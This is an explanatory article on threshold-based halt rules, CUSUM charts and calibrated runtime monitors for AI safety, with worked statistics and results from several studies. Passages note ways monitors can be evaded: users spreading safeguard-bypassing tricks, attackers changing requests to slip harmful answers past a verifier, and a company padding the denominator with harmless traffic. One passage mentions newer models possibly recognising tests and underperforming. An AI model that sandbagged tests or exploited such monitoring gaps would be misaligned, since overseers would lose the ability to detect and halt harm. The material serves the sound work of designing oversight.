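# Threshold-based halt rules and ratio metrics for monitoring AI system safety

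## How a ratio becomes a halt rule, and how the rule can go wrong

A ratio metric is one quantity divided by another. Most published numbers about the safety of AI systems are ratios, such as content policy violations per thousand answers, crashes per million miles, or one model's failure rate over another's. Division makes systems of different sizes comparable. A chatbot that handles ten times as many conversations this year as last will almost certainly produce more bad ones, so the count alone doesn't show whether the chatbot got worse.

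A ratio becomes a halt rule when someone sets in advance a threshold at which the system has to stop. A complete halt rule names the metric, the period it covers, the threshold, the action that follows a crossing, and the conditions for restarting. If a rule omits one of these, somebody has to decide it later and under pressure, quite possibly the people who would lose most from a stop.

The statistics behind such rules predate AI. Walter Shewhart, an engineer at Bell Labs, sketched the first control chart in 1924 so that factory staff could tell ordinary variation in output from a real fault. In 1945 Abraham Wald published a test for evaluating evidence one item at a time, and in 1954 E. S. Page of Cambridge adapted the idea into a chart for processes that run indefinitely. Hospitals use Page's chart to monitor surgical results, and by 2026 researchers were applying it to the output of language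 models.

### Proportions, rates and comparisons

Ratio metrics come in three kinds, which fail in different ways. In a proportion, the numerator counts some of the items that the denominator counts. For example, if reviewers check 1,000 answers and 10 break the policy, the proportion is 1%. A proportion cannot exceed 1, and if the answers are independent, you can calculate its random variation from the proportion and the number of answers checked.

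A rate per unit of exposure divides events by an amount of activity, such as miles or hours of operation. Seeing no events is weak evidence that the true rate is near zero. If events occur independently at a true rate $r$, the chance of seeing none over an exposure $E$ is $e^{-rE}$, which falls to 5% when $rE$ is about 3. At 95% confidence, 10,000 hours without an event therefore rules out only rates above about 3 per 10,000 hours.

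A comparison divides the rate of one system by the rate of another, the reference system. The rate of driverless-taxi crashes over that of human drivers is an example. A comparison answers the question people usually care about (is this worse than what we had?), but it carries the noise of both rates. For rare events the standard deviation of the logarithm of the ratio is roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{x_1}+\frac{1}{x_2}}$$

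where $x_1$ and $x_2$ are the two event counts. Suppose one system has 20 failures and the reference system 10, over equal exposure. The ratio is 2, which sounds alarming. The 95% interval runs from about 0.94 to 4.3, so the data do not quite exclude two equally safe systems. A comparison also moves when the reference system changes and the system under test does not.

### A halt rule for city control systems

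Mushkani (2025), in *Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems*, sets out a halt rule in unusual detail. The proposal concerns software that runs traffic lights, heating in public buildings and the rationing of electricity during shortages, and it would give residents and city bodies a formal power to suspend that software. One of its triggers is a comparison, the disparity ratio $D$. In slightly simplified notation,

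$$D=\frac{H_g/B_g}{H_o/B_o}$$

where $H_g$ is the harm that falls on a designated group, $B_g$ is that group's normal demand, and $H_o$ and $B_o$ are the same quantities for everyone else. In a power shortage the harm is electricity that customers wanted and did not get. A value of 1 means that both groups lose the same share of their demand. The illustrative threshold is 1.2, at which the designated group loses 20% more, relative to its demand, than the rest of the city.

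When $D$ reaches 1.2, the city's designated controller may pause the algorithm for up to 72 hours. A simpler fallback policy, which engineers have tested beforehand, then takes over. It rotates power cuts between districts under a cap on disparity and keeps clinics and elevators supplied. The system logs the evidence, notifies those concerned, and starts a timer and a review. Duty engineers can act more quickly in immediate danger, pausing the algorithm for up to four hours. A civic board can impose a hold of up to 30 days when the harm is persistent or systemic. If the fallback keeps the designated group's loss rate within 1.2 times the others' at every step, then adding up the steps shows that $D$ over the whole pause cannot exceed 1.2.

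The monitors used alongside $D$ include a hazard rate with a default threshold of $10^{-4}$ per hour, or one event in 10,000 hours. By the arithmetic above, an operator would need about 30,000 hours without an event, nearly three and a half years, to show from experience that the rate is below the threshold. Mushkani therefore uses a predicted rate, so the trigger can be no more reliable than the model that makes the prediction.

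In a simulated day of shortage, 76.51 megawatt-hours (MWh) of demand had to go unmet. A controller that minimised cost cut 49.72 MWh from customers with medical or accessibility needs and 26.78 MWh from everyone else, which gave a $D$ of 5.61. (For $D$ to equal 5.61, the protected customers' demand must have been about a third of the others'.) With the override in force, protected customers lost 14.22 MWh and the others lost 62.29 MWh, and $D$ fell to 0.69.

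$D$ improved eightfold, but the city went without exactly as much electricity as before, because Mushkani held the total constant to isolate who bears the loss. For the general customers, the ratio after the override is 1/0.69, or 1.45, well above 1.2. The rule does not trigger because it protects only one group. That is defensible when the group includes people with medical needs, but it is a choice, made by setting the numerator and denominator, where few readers will look for it.

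The proposal is less complete on restarting. It limits how long each pause may last, but doesn't specify what value of $D$ must hold before the original controller returns, or the period over which $D$ is averaged. A system whose $D$ stays near 1.2 could switch repeatedly between the original controller and its fallback, though reviewers are asked to record oscillations on the worksheet for trial runs. The simulations are also deterministic runs on synthetic data without confidence intervals, and the partner organisations that helped with the design endorsed none of the numbers. The paper is very useful for understanding the parts of a halt rule, but it offers no evidence that 1.2 is the right threshold.

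### What counts as an error

A halt rule can stop a system that was acceptably safe (a false halt) or fail to stop one that was unsafe (a missed halt). A correct halt can also come late. The detection delay is the time or activity between the start of a problem and the halt. For a system in continuous use, this delay is often what matters most, because a persistent fault will eventually trigger almost any rule, and the harm depends on how much happens before then.

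Lowering the threshold shortens the delay before a halt but causes more false halts, and raising it does the reverse. Calibration sets the threshold from labelled past data so that a stated error rate holds, but the tradeoff remains.

A monitor's measured delay depends on how missed cases are counted. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), which evaluates monitors for language models, measures the share of safe sequences that a monitor wrongly flags, the share of unsafe sequences that it correctly flags, and the average fraction of a sequence that passes before a correct alarm. That average covers only the unsafe sequences the monitor caught, so a monitor that immediately catches the three most blatant cases out of a hundred and misses the rest would have an excellent delay. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026), a study of detectors for the point where a model starts to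 make things up, counts a miss as the longest possible delay. It also adjusts every detector to the same frequency of false alarms before comparing their delays. Without that adjustment the comparison means little, because any detector can be quick if it is allowed enough false alarms.

### A limit on each day's count

Suppose reviewers check 1,000 randomly chosen responses from a chatbot every day, and 1% normally violate the company's policy. The count will vary around 10. If the responses are independent, its standard deviation is

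$$\sqrt{np(1-p)}=\sqrt{1000\times 0.01\times 0.99}\approx 3.15$$

where $n$ is the number checked and $p$ the baseline rate. Shewhart's convention puts the control limit three standard deviations from the average, here at $10+3\times 3.15=19.4$. Counts are whole numbers, so the rule halts the chatbot on any day with 20 violations or more.

When nothing has changed, the binomial distribution gives a 0.33% chance of 20 or more. That is a false halt about once in 304 days. It sounds rare, but the rule takes a fresh chance every day, and the probability of at least one false halt in a year is

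$$1-(1-0.0033)^{365}\approx 0.70.$$

An operator who adopts this rule should expect it to halt a healthy chatbot at least once in most years, and should decide beforehand how to check whether a halt was a false alarm.

The usual textbook false-alarm rate is a little lower. *New Sensitizing Runs Rules for Shewhart type Control Charts with Applications* (2010) notes that a standard chart for a normally distributed measurement gives a false alarm every 370.4 points on average. Half of those alarms are on the low side, which a safety rule would ignore. Counts of rare events have a longer tail above the average than below it, so a limit three standard deviations above the average gives more false alarms for these counts than for a normally distributed measurement.

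Independence matters too. Violations arrive in clusters when, say, a trick for getting round the model's safeguards spreads among users in an afternoon, and one bad day may make the next more likely. *Statistical process control via p-values* (2026) proves a bound for the case where nothing is known about how the days hang together: with a false-alarm chance of $\alpha$ per period, the average time to the first false alarm is at least

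$$\frac{1}{2\alpha}+\frac{1}{2}.$$

For the chatbot, that is 152 days, half the figure for the independent case. The figure returns to $1/\alpha$ if each day's chance stays at or below $\alpha$ regardless of what happened on earlier days.

If the true rate doubles to 2%, the average count rises to the halt threshold of 20, and the rule triggers on 53% of days. The halt comes after 1.9 days on average, which is respectable for such a simple rule.

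The rule works much worse when the denominator is only 100 checks a day, giving more false halts and missing more real increases. The average count is 1, the standard deviation 0.995, and the three-standard-deviation limit 3.98, so the rule halts at 4 violations. A healthy chatbot reaches 4 on 1.8% of days, so the operator can expect six or seven false halts a year and is nearly certain to have at least one. When the true rate doubles, the rule halts on only 14% of days. Raising the halt threshold to 5 violations brings false halts back to the earlier level, but the rule then detects a doubling on only one day in twenty.

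| Checked per day | Halts at | False halts, share of days | At least one false halt in a year | Days that trigger if the rate doubles | Average delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 20 (2%) | 0.33% | 70% | 53% | 1.9 days |
| 100 | 4 (4%) | 1.8% | 99.9% | 14% | 7 days |
| 100 | 5 (5%) | 0.34% | 71% | 5% | 20 days |

The top and bottom rows have nearly equal false-halt rates, so their delays can be compared fairly. The rule with the larger daily sample takes two days to halt the chatbot, and the one with the smaller sample takes twenty. If the chatbot gives a million answers a day, the doubling adds 10,000 violations daily, and the rule with the smaller sample allows roughly 180,000 more of these extra violations before the halt. Yet the two rules check almost the same number of responses before halting, about 1,900 and 2,000. Detecting a doubling takes a roughly fixed number of checked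 responses, so the delay in days depends on the size of the daily sample.

### Pooling evidence across days

A daily limit applies to each day's violations separately. Five consecutive days with 19 violations each would never trigger the rule above, even though 95 violations in 5,000 responses is more than six standard deviations above the expected 50. Wald's test and Page's chart both carry over evidence from earlier days.

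Both start from the likelihood ratio, which measures how much better one hypothesis predicts an observation than another does. Let $p_0$ be the baseline rate and $p_1$ the smallest rate that would be unacceptable. Each response $t$ then earns a score

$$W_t=\begin{cases}\log\dfrac{p_1}{p_0} & \text{if it violates the policy}\\[2ex] \log\dfrac{1-p_1}{1-p_0} & \text{if it does not.}\end{cases}$$

With $p_0$ at 1% and $p_1$ at 2%, a violation scores $+0.693$ and a clean response $-0.0102$, so 68 clean responses cancel one violation.

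Wald's sequential probability ratio test adds up the scores and stops as soon as the sum leaves a set range. Let $\alpha$ be the false-halt probability that the operator will tolerate and $\beta$ the missed-halt probability. The test classifies the system as unsafe when the sum rises to about $\log\frac{1-\beta}{\alpha}$ and safe when it falls to about $\log\frac{\beta}{1-\alpha}$. If both probabilities are 1%, the range runs from $-4.6$ to $+4.6$. In the chatbot example, the test needs on average roughly 1,200 responses if the true rate is 2% and 1,400 if it is 1%. A test with the same error rates but a fixed sample size needs about 3,100. The sequential test needs fewer on average because it can stop early when the evidence is clear.

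Wald's test suits a question with an end, such as whether to release a model. It fits continuous monitoring badly, because a system that earned the verdict "safe" in March can go wrong in April. Page's cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, deals with that by dropping the lower edge of the corridor and refusing to let the sum go below zero:

$$C_t=\max(0,\;C_{t-1}+W_t),\qquad C_0=0.$$

The rule halts when $C_t$ reaches a threshold $h$. *Statistical process monitoring to improve quality assurance of inpatient care* gives the chart in this form for hospitals, where $p_0$ and $p_1$ become the baseline and unacceptable rates of adverse events. The floor at zero is important because without it $C_t$ could fall far below zero during a long good spell, which would delay the halt if the system then deteriorated. *Debate*, a comparison of ways to monitor surgical performance, gives this as the reason for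 the floor.

At the chatbot's normal rate, each violation comes with about 99 clean responses. The violation adds 0.69 to the sum and the clean responses subtract 1.01, so the sum keeps falling back to zero. At a 2% rate, each violation comes with only 49 clean responses, which subtract 0.50, so the sum rises by about 0.2 per violation until it reaches $h$. If $h$ is set to give false halts as often as the daily limit does, the five days of 19 violations would push the sum past it around the end of the second day.

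The gain depends on the size of the change and the sample size. The table below gives approximate average delays for the chatbot. In every row, each rule causes a false halt about once in 300 days, and the CUSUM's $p_1$ equals the new rate.

| Checked per day | Change in true rate | Daily limit | CUSUM |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1% to 2% | 1.9 days | 1.5 days |
| 1,000 | 1% to 1.5% | 8 days | 4 days |
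| 100 | 1% to 2% | 20 days | 9 days |

When the sample is large, the daily limit detects a doubling nearly as well as a CUSUM, and an operator might prefer it because everybody understands it. The CUSUM's advantage grows when a single day provides little evidence. Factory measurements show the same pattern. In a worked comparison by the statistical software maker JMP, a shift of one standard deviation takes about 44 points to show up on a Shewhart chart and about 10 on a CUSUM, which also gives fewer false alarms. Bourazas (2026) states more generally in *Statistical Process Control* that, for such measurements, a CUSUM tuned to a given shift detects it faster on average than any other chart with the same average time between false alarms.

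Real data support this. *Adaptive CUSUM Chart for Real-Time Monitoring of Bivariate Event Data* (2025) applies both kinds of chart to records of escalator breakdowns and repairs. The CUSUM raised an alarm by the 16th observation, even at a setting that allows one false alarm in about 3,000 observations. The Shewhart chart raised none, even at a setting that allows one in 50, because no single observation was extreme enough. The gain on language models so far looks smaller. In *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset*, replacing a plain threshold with a CUSUM on the same score shortened the detection delay by 4.5 tokens (word fragments), with a 95% interval of 1.8 to 7.1.

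Small changes take a long time to detect with any chart. *You Cannot Pick a Provider From the Price List* (2026) uses a CUSUM to monitor companies that host open-weight models, in case one that passed its checks later starts giving worse answers. The expected delay in detecting a fall in accuracy of size $\Delta$ grows as $1/\Delta^2$, so a fall half as large takes about four times as long to detect.

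A CUSUM also accumulates any error in the baseline rate. If the chatbot's normal rate is 1.5% but was measured as 1%, the chart tuned to a doubling will halt the system about every five days even when nothing has changed. The daily limit, which uses only one day's data, would do so about every eight days. Hospitals have a similar problem when one surgeon takes sicker patients than another, so they adjust each score for the patient's risk. An AI developer could adjust for the type of request in the same way if it had a reliable estimate of how often each type goes wrong.

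### Harmless traffic in the denominator

Better charts reduce errors caused by chance, but not those caused by a change in the ratio's denominator. In its bad state, the chatbot gives a million responses a day, of which 20,000 violate the policy. The rate is 2%, and the daily limit with 1,000 checks halts the chatbot on about 53% of days. The company then launches a popular feature that writes birthday messages, which adds another million responses a day, all harmless. The 20,000 daily violations continue, but the rate falls to 1%, its normal level, and the chance of a halt on a given day falls to 0.33%.

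A larger sample makes this worse, if anything. Reviewers who checked all two million responses would find a rate of 1.00% with no sampling error, and a CUSUM would stay near zero. Both procedures estimate the ratio correctly, but the ratio no longer tracks the harm.

The rule can also halt the chatbot when the amount of harm has not changed. Suppose that in the healthy state, with 10,000 violations in a million responses, harmless traffic halves over a holiday while the number of violations stays the same. The rate becomes 10,000 out of 505,000, or 1.98%, and the rule halts the chatbot on about every second day. Both kinds of error can occur without anyone gaming the metric, but adding harmless traffic would be one of the cheapest ways for a company to avoid a halt.

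The fix has to come from the choice of metric. The rule could divide violations by risky requests only, so that birthday messages drop out of the denominator, or it could set a second limit on the estimated number of violations per day. The first option requires someone to decide which requests are risky, and the second will eventually halt any system whose use keeps growing, however safe each answer is. A sensible rule might use both a rate and a count, and specify which takes priority when only one exceeds its limit.

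### An estimate just short of the line

A threshold is an exact number, but the result compared with it is an uncertain estimate. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, ran trials in which experts worked on a difficult written biology task, some with a model's help and some with only the internet. The metric is the average score of the group with the model divided by the average score of the control group. In its system card for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November 2025, Anthropic reports that it had registered in advance a ratio above 2 as "an important signal of increasing model capabilities". The ratio for Opus 4.5 was 1.97, compared with 1.82 for the earlier Claude Opus 4 and 1.32 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

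The card gives no confidence intervals for these ratios. It reports an average score of 0.668 for the group that used Opus 4.5, and dividing by the ratio of 1.97 gives a control group average of about 0.339. If the control group, which did not use the model, had averaged about 0.005 lower, the ratio would have reached the signal level of 2.

How seriously to take half a hundredth depends on the size of the groups. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), part of that nonprofit's comparison of AI companies, records 8 to 10 participants per group in an earlier Anthropic trial. If, for illustration, the Opus 4.5 trial had ten people in each group and individual scores had a standard deviation of 0.15, the 95% interval around 1.97 would run from about 1.4 to 2.7. Both the signal level and Opus 4's 1.82 would fall well inside it. On the same assumptions, an experiment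 that could tell 1.97 from 2 would need over 4,000 experts in each group, and it is doubtful that anyone could recruit that many.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, make the same complaint about the series as a whole. They describe the ratios as small-sample estimates and warn that the apparent approach to 2 may be noise. The apparent step back afterwards, when Anthropic judged Claude Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than its predecessor, may also be noise. They add that newer models sometimes recognise a test and may underperform in it, which no interval would reveal. Participants also had four days in the Opus 4.5 trial but two in the Opus 4 trial, and the control group with more time scored higher. Anthropic reasonably compared each model with its own control group, so 1.82 and 1.97 have different denominators, and the difference between them does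 not cleanly measure how much the model improved.

Anthropic's signal level was never a halt rule. The company described it as highly conservative, said that it might revise it, and paired it with a separate criterion on critical errors, which Opus 4.5 also did not meet (it averaged 5.8 errors, and fewer than 4.5 would have been a signal). If a developer did tie a halt to such a ratio, it would also have to decide how the rule treats the confidence interval. The rule could stop work unless the whole interval lies below 2, or only if the whole interval lies above 2. With an interval from 1.4 to 2.7, the first version halts work and the second does not. The first version misses fewer necessary halts but causes more unnecessary ones, so the choice depends on how harmful each kind of error would be.

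Anterola and colleagues sketch a cautious threshold for biological risk. It would trigger once the 90th percentile of the simulated increase in risk exceeded a value such as 2, so that wide uncertainty would count towards a trigger. They concede that the estimates such a rule needs do not exist yet. Anthropic has changed the wording of the policy threshold that trials like these inform. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the threshold used to cover AI that can "significantly help" those who seek novel weapons, and now covers AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce human expertise. Anthropic says its models may meet the old description but do not meet the new one.

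## A monitor that stops a language model in mid-answer

Daily limits and CUSUM charts halt a whole chatbot based on a sample of its finished answers, by which time many bad answers have reached users. A monitor can instead score each answer as the model writes it and stop only that answer if the score crosses a threshold. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs*, a July 2026 workshop paper by Mona Schirmer of the University of Amsterdam and colleagues, tests a very simple monitor of this kind. The operator chooses the threshold beforehand using a ratio metric, the share of safe answers that the monitor wrongly stops.

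### A score at every step

A step may be a single token, a line of reasoning or a whole reply in a longer conversation. After each step $t$, a verifier (usually a second model) reads the output so far and returns a score $s_t$, such as its estimated probability that the output is safe. The operator chooses what "safe" means. In the experiments on mathematics, it means that the final answer is correct.

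The monitor raises an alarm the first time the score falls below a threshold $\lambda$, without averaging scores. The operator decides what happens next, such as ending the answer, calling a stronger verifier or asking a person to look.

Only the lowest score in an answer therefore matters. Call it $m$. The two error rates are

$$R_{\text{false}}(\lambda)=P(m<\lambda\mid\text{safe}),\qquad R_{\text{missed}}(\lambda)=P(m\ge\lambda\mid\text{unsafe}).$$

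Raising $\lambda$ causes more false alarms and fewer missed detections. Both rates are per answer, not per step, because each step adds another chance of a false alarm, as each day did under the daily limit.

### Choosing the threshold

To calibrate the monitor, the operator collects $n$ answers known to be safe, runs the verifier over them, and works out the share $\hat R(\lambda)$ that each candidate threshold would have stopped. Taking the threshold at which this share is exactly 5% would be slightly too optimistic, because that choice fits the accidents of one sample. Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Risk Control*, correct for this by adding, in effect, one more false alarm to the count. For a target rate $\varepsilon$, the threshold is

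$$\hat\lambda=\max\left\{\lambda:\ \frac{n}{n+1}\hat R(\lambda)+\frac{1}{n+1}\le\varepsilon\right\}.$$

With 99 safe answers in the calibration set and a 5% target, a threshold that stops $k$ of them qualifies if $k/100+1/100\le 0.05$, so it can raise at most four false alarms on that set.

If a new safe answer comes from the same source as the 99 calibration answers, it is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all are ranked by their lowest score. The threshold is the fifth-lowest calibration score, so the monitor stops the new answer only if it ranks in the bottom five, which has a 5% chance. This holds however good the verifier is and however its scores are distributed.

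Conformal risk control requires the error rate to move in one direction as the threshold $\lambda$ moves. The false alarm rate does, but some ratios that an operator might prefer do not. For example, the share of alarms that are false can rise or fall when $\lambda$ goes up, because true alarms increase along with false ones. Angelopoulos and colleagues show that their guarantee can fail by an arbitrary amount for such measures. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) splits the original proof into two steps, showing first that movement in one direction implies stability and then that stability implies the guarantee. The guarantee therefore also holds if stability is established another way.

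The 5% is an average over all the calibration sets the operator might have drawn, but the operator has only one. With 99 answers in the calibration set and no tied scores, the true false alarm rate exceeds 5% in about 44% of draws and exceeds 8% in about 10% of them.

Bates, Angelopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Distribution-Free, Risk-Controlling Prediction Sets*, offer a stricter method. For each candidate threshold, the operator computes an upper confidence bound $U(\lambda,n,\delta)$, a value that the true false alarm rate stays below with probability at least $1-\delta$. The threshold is then

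$$\hat\lambda=\max\{\lambda:\ U(\lambda,n,\delta)\le\varepsilon\},$$

and the true rate is at most $\varepsilon$ in all but a fraction $\delta$ of calibration draws. Bates and colleagues treat 10% as a typical $\delta$. Schirmer and colleagues compute $U$ with the Hoeffding-Bentkus bound, which combines two general inequalities about averages. At $\delta=10\%$ the methods compare as follows.

| Safe answers in calibration set | Method | False alarms allowed | Average true rate | Chance that the true rate exceeds 5% |
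|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99 | Conformal risk control | 4 | 5% | 44% |
| 99 | Upper confidence bound | 1 | 2% | 4% |
| 999 | Conformal risk control | 49 | 5% | 48% |
| 999 | Upper confidence bound | 37 | 3.8% | 3% |

More data makes an overshoot under conformal risk control smaller, but not less likely. With 999 answers, only about one draw in ten gives a true rate above 5.9%. The stricter method gives up some detections in exchange for its guarantee, and here it gives up slightly more than it needs to. Bates and colleagues advise using an exact binomial calculation whenever each case is either right or wrong, as here, and that would allow 40 false alarms instead of 37.

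At a 5% target, conformal risk control also needs at least 19 safe answers for calibration, and the stricter method needs at least 45. With fewer, no useful threshold qualifies and the monitor never fires. A company that calibrates once and then serves millions of users relies on a single calibration sample, which is a good reason to prefer the stricter method when data are plentiful.

An operator who worries more about missed detections can run either procedure on unsafe answers and take the smallest threshold that keeps $R_{\text{missed}}$ within the target. When Schirmer and colleagues did this, the missed detection rate stayed at the level they had set, but the false alarm rate rose, more so for the stronger of their two models. A single threshold can hold both rates at chosen levels only if the verifier separates safe from unsafe answers well enough.

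### A monitor that uses the whole history

The simple rule ignores the path that the scores took. Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues (2025), in *E-valuator*, use all of it. Their monitor computes

$$M_t=\frac{p_0(s_1,\dots,s_t)}{p_1(s_1,\dots,s_t)},$$

where $p_0$ is the probability density of that sequence of scores in answers that fail and $p_1$ the density in answers that succeed. This is a likelihood ratio like the one in Wald's test, except that the scores may depend on each other. If the ratio is exact, then the chance that $M_t$ ever reaches $1/\varepsilon$ in a successful answer is at most $\varepsilon$, however long the answer runs. For a 5% target the threshold is 20, and the operator needs no data to set it.

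In practice $p_0$ and $p_1$ are unknown, so Sadhuka and colleagues estimate the ratio by training a separate classifier for each step on labelled examples. One version of the monitor, e-valuator-anytime, keeps the theoretical threshold of $1/\varepsilon$ and relies on the estimate being good. The other, e-valuator-PAC, records the highest $M_t$ in each successful calibration answer and sets its threshold from those values with a high-probability bound. This calibration is nearly the same as in the upper-confidence-bound method, but it is applied to a more elaborate score.

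Sadhuka and colleagues divide the permitted error between the false alarm rate and the chance of drawing an unrepresentative calibration sample. For a 5% target, they allot 4.5% to the first and 0.5% to the second, which requires at least 116 successful answers to set the threshold, in addition to those used to train the classifiers. They found that a few hundred calibration answers were enough in practice.

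### Results on mathematics and harmful conversations

In the first experiment, Schirmer and colleagues gave two models problems from MATH, a standard collection of mathematics questions. Claude Haiku 4.5 solved 90% of the problems and Mistral-7B-Instruct solved 26%. OpenAI's o3-mini supplied the labels by comparing each final answer with the known solution. The verifier was a version of Alibaba's Qwen trained to judge individual steps of mathematical reasoning.

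Harmful content came from two further collections. In Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, people try over several turns to get harmful replies from a model, and each conversation includes a rating of whether the attempt succeeded. The verifier for these conversations was Llama Guard, a general safety classifier. FineHarm consists of single exchanges, and its verifier was a small Qwen model fine-tuned on FineHarm's training data to detect harm token by token.

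The single-threshold monitors and e-valuator-PAC stayed within their false-alarm bounds in every experiment. E-valuator-anytime exceeded its bound on Mistral's solutions at the 5% and 10% targets, the ones an operator would most likely want. The likely cause is error in the estimated ratio, since the threshold of $1/\varepsilon$ is valid only for the exact ratio. Sadhuka and colleagues had already seen a closely related monitor exceed its bound, with 41% false alarms at a 40% target on HotpotQA, a set of questions that need several facts to answer.

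Detection and delay varied more. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, an article from deeplearning.ai, gives approximate figures for conformal risk control and e-valuator at a 20% false alarm target. Delay is measured as a share of the answer or conversation. The published delays leave out missed cases, so the last column includes them and counts each as a 100% delay.

| Data | Monitor | Unsafe cases detected | Delay when detected | Delay counting misses |
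|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, Mistral | Single threshold | 80% | 35% | 48% |
| | E-valuator | 80% | 40% | 52% |
| MATH, Claude | Single threshold | 75% | 40% | 55% |
| | E-valuator | 76% | 49% | 61% |
| FineHarm | Single threshold | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| | E-valuator | 99.5% | 14% | 14% |
| Red-teaming conversations | Single threshold | 32% | 26% | 76% |
| | E-valuator | 54% | 55% | 76% |

Schirmer and colleagues conclude that the simple monitor is competitive and raises its alarms earlier. This holds for mathematics whether or not misses are counted, but on the red-teaming conversations the simple monitor's twofold lead in speed disappears once its misses are included. On these figures, an operator concerned mainly with harmful conversations would do better with e-valuator.

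Sadhuka and colleagues had judged single thresholds much less favourably. Among the alternatives they tested was a single threshold on the raw score with high-probability calibration, which is close to Schirmer's stricter monitor. On HotpotQA at a 40% target, it detected 36% of failures with 12% false alarms, while e-valuator detected 78% with 31% false alarms.

The single threshold's false alarm rate of 12% was far below the 40% limit, which may be due to the scorer. In that study, Claude Haiku 3.5 scored the tool-using agents by writing out a probability after each tool call. Written probabilities tend to bunch on round numbers, and a threshold can't separate cases with the same score. This doesn't explain the study's result on MATH, where the scorer gave finer-grained values and e-valuator still stopped failing solutions sooner, after 5.5 steps on average at a 30% target, compared with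 at least 6.8 for the alternatives. The studies used different models and verifiers and measured delay differently, so they don't establish which monitor is better in general.

### When the scorer is poor

The false alarm guarantee holds for any scorer, even a useless one. A verifier that returned random numbers would pass calibration at 5%, then stop 5% of safe answers and 5% of unsafe ones. A monitor should therefore be judged by how far its detection rate exceeds the target false alarm rate. By that standard, the single threshold's 32% detection rate on the red-teaming conversations is poor, since stopping conversations at random would have caught 20%.

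Running a second model beside the first at every step takes a lot of computation, so Schirmer and colleagues also tried a signal that adds almost none. A language model assigns a probability to each token it writes, and they used the lowest probability in each step as the score, on the theory that an unusually uncertain token points to a mistake. On Mistral's MATH solutions, at a target of about 30%, monitors with the Qwen verifier detected more than 90% of wrong solutions, while monitors with the token-probability score detected about 50%, compared with 30% by chance. All four monitors detected many fewer wrong solutions with the token-probability score, so the choice of scorer mattered far more here than the choice between a single threshold and a sequential test.

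### When live traffic differs from the calibration data

The argument from ranks fails if new answers come from a different source than the calibration answers. Suppose that 10% of a chatbot's safe answers concern medicine, and that the monitor wrongly stops 41% of those but only 1% of the rest. The overall false alarm rate is 5%, which is the target. If medicine grows to 20% of safe answers, the rate rises to 9%, even though the monitor's false alarm rate for each kind of answer hasn't changed. The birthday messages in the earlier example distorted a ratio in the same way, by changing the mix in its denominator.

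Angelopoulos and colleagues bound the damage with the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Their general bound adds one such distance for every calibration example. In the medical example the distance is 0.1, so with 99 calibration examples the limit would be 5% plus 990%, which is above 100% and therefore rules nothing out.

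A simpler argument does much better when live answers are independent of the calibration set. An alarm is an event, so its probability can't differ between the two distributions by more than their distance $d$. Conformal risk control then gives

$$E[R_{\text{false}}^{\text{live}}]\le\varepsilon+d,$$

or at most 15% in the example, where the actual rate was 9%. The difficulty is that an operator seldom knows $d$.

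If the operator can measure how the mix of inputs has changed, they can correct the threshold by reweighting the calibration set. Each medical answer would get a weight of 2, because medicine's share has doubled, and every other answer would get a weight of 0.89. Angelopoulos and colleagues prove that this restores the guarantee when only the mix of inputs has changed and the relation between inputs and labels has not. Reweighting would not help against people who change their requests specifically to get harmful answers past the verifier. Their attempts barely affect the false alarm rate, since that rate covers only safe answers, but they can reduce detection while the guarantee still formally holds.

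An operator can also look for drift directly by labelling a fresh sample of live answers every week. An ordinary test repeated every week would produce more and more false warnings, as the daily limit did. GLIDE's *Monitors*, the documentation of a software library for evaluating AI systems, describes a check that remains valid however often the operator looks. It keeps a running average of the error rate and warns when the average's lower confidence limit, adjusted for repeated looks, rises above a set value.

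The running average covers the whole history, so it is slow to reflect changes. Suppose the false alarm rate has been 4% for 50 weeks and then jumps to 10%. Even without sampling noise, the average takes another ten weeks to reach 5%. If the jump had come after only ten weeks at 4%, the average would have taken two. Averaging over recent weeks alone removes most of this delay.

### Putting a price on the errors

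An error rate doesn't show how much an error costs. Research on self-driving cars and drones ran into this problem before monitors for language models did. Guerin, Ferreira and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors*, proposed three measures. Let $S$ be how safely an episode goes and $M$ how much of its task the system completes. With averages taken over the situations that the system will meet,

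$$\begin{aligned}
\text{safety gain}&=E[S_{\text{with monitor}}-S_{\text{without}}]\\
\text{residual hazard}&=E[S_{\text{perfect model}}-S_{\text{with monitor}}]\\
\text{availability cost}&=E[M_{\text{without}}-M_{\text{with monitor}}].
\end{aligned}$$

The safety gain and the residual hazard add up to the total hazard of the unmonitored system. If every error is equally bad, the safety gain is the share of all answers that are wrong and caught, the residual hazard is the share that are wrong and missed, and the availability cost is the share that are right but stopped.

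These measures give information about the MATH results that the error rates don't. The table below takes 1,000 answers from each model, uses the approximate detection figures for the single threshold, and assumes a false alarm rate of exactly 20%.

| Per 1,000 answers | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Mistral-7B-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught (safety gain) | 75 | 592 |
| Wrong answers missed (residual hazard) | 25 | 148 |
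| Correct answers stopped (availability cost) | 180 | 52 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 71% | 8% |

The monitors have the same false alarm rate and similar detection, but most alarms on Claude's answers are mistakes because Claude makes few errors. Claude's monitor stops 2.4 correct answers for every wrong one it catches, so it is worth using only if a wrong answer does more than 2.4 times as much harm as losing a correct one. An operator who upgrades to a better model should therefore expect an unchanged monitor to stop more correct answers for each error it catches, and should probably lower the monitor's target.

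Guerin and colleagues also simulated a car that brakes for pedestrians, in 53 runs with disturbances such as smoke and sun glare. The monitor scored well when judged frame by frame on whether it spotted the vision system's errors, with a safety gain of 0.187 and an availability cost of only 0.065. Over whole runs, it prevented half of the accidents, which occurred in 15% of runs without it, but it cut the car's driving time by 80%. An emergency stop ended the run in their simulation, so one false alarm among 220 frames was enough to leave the car stopped.

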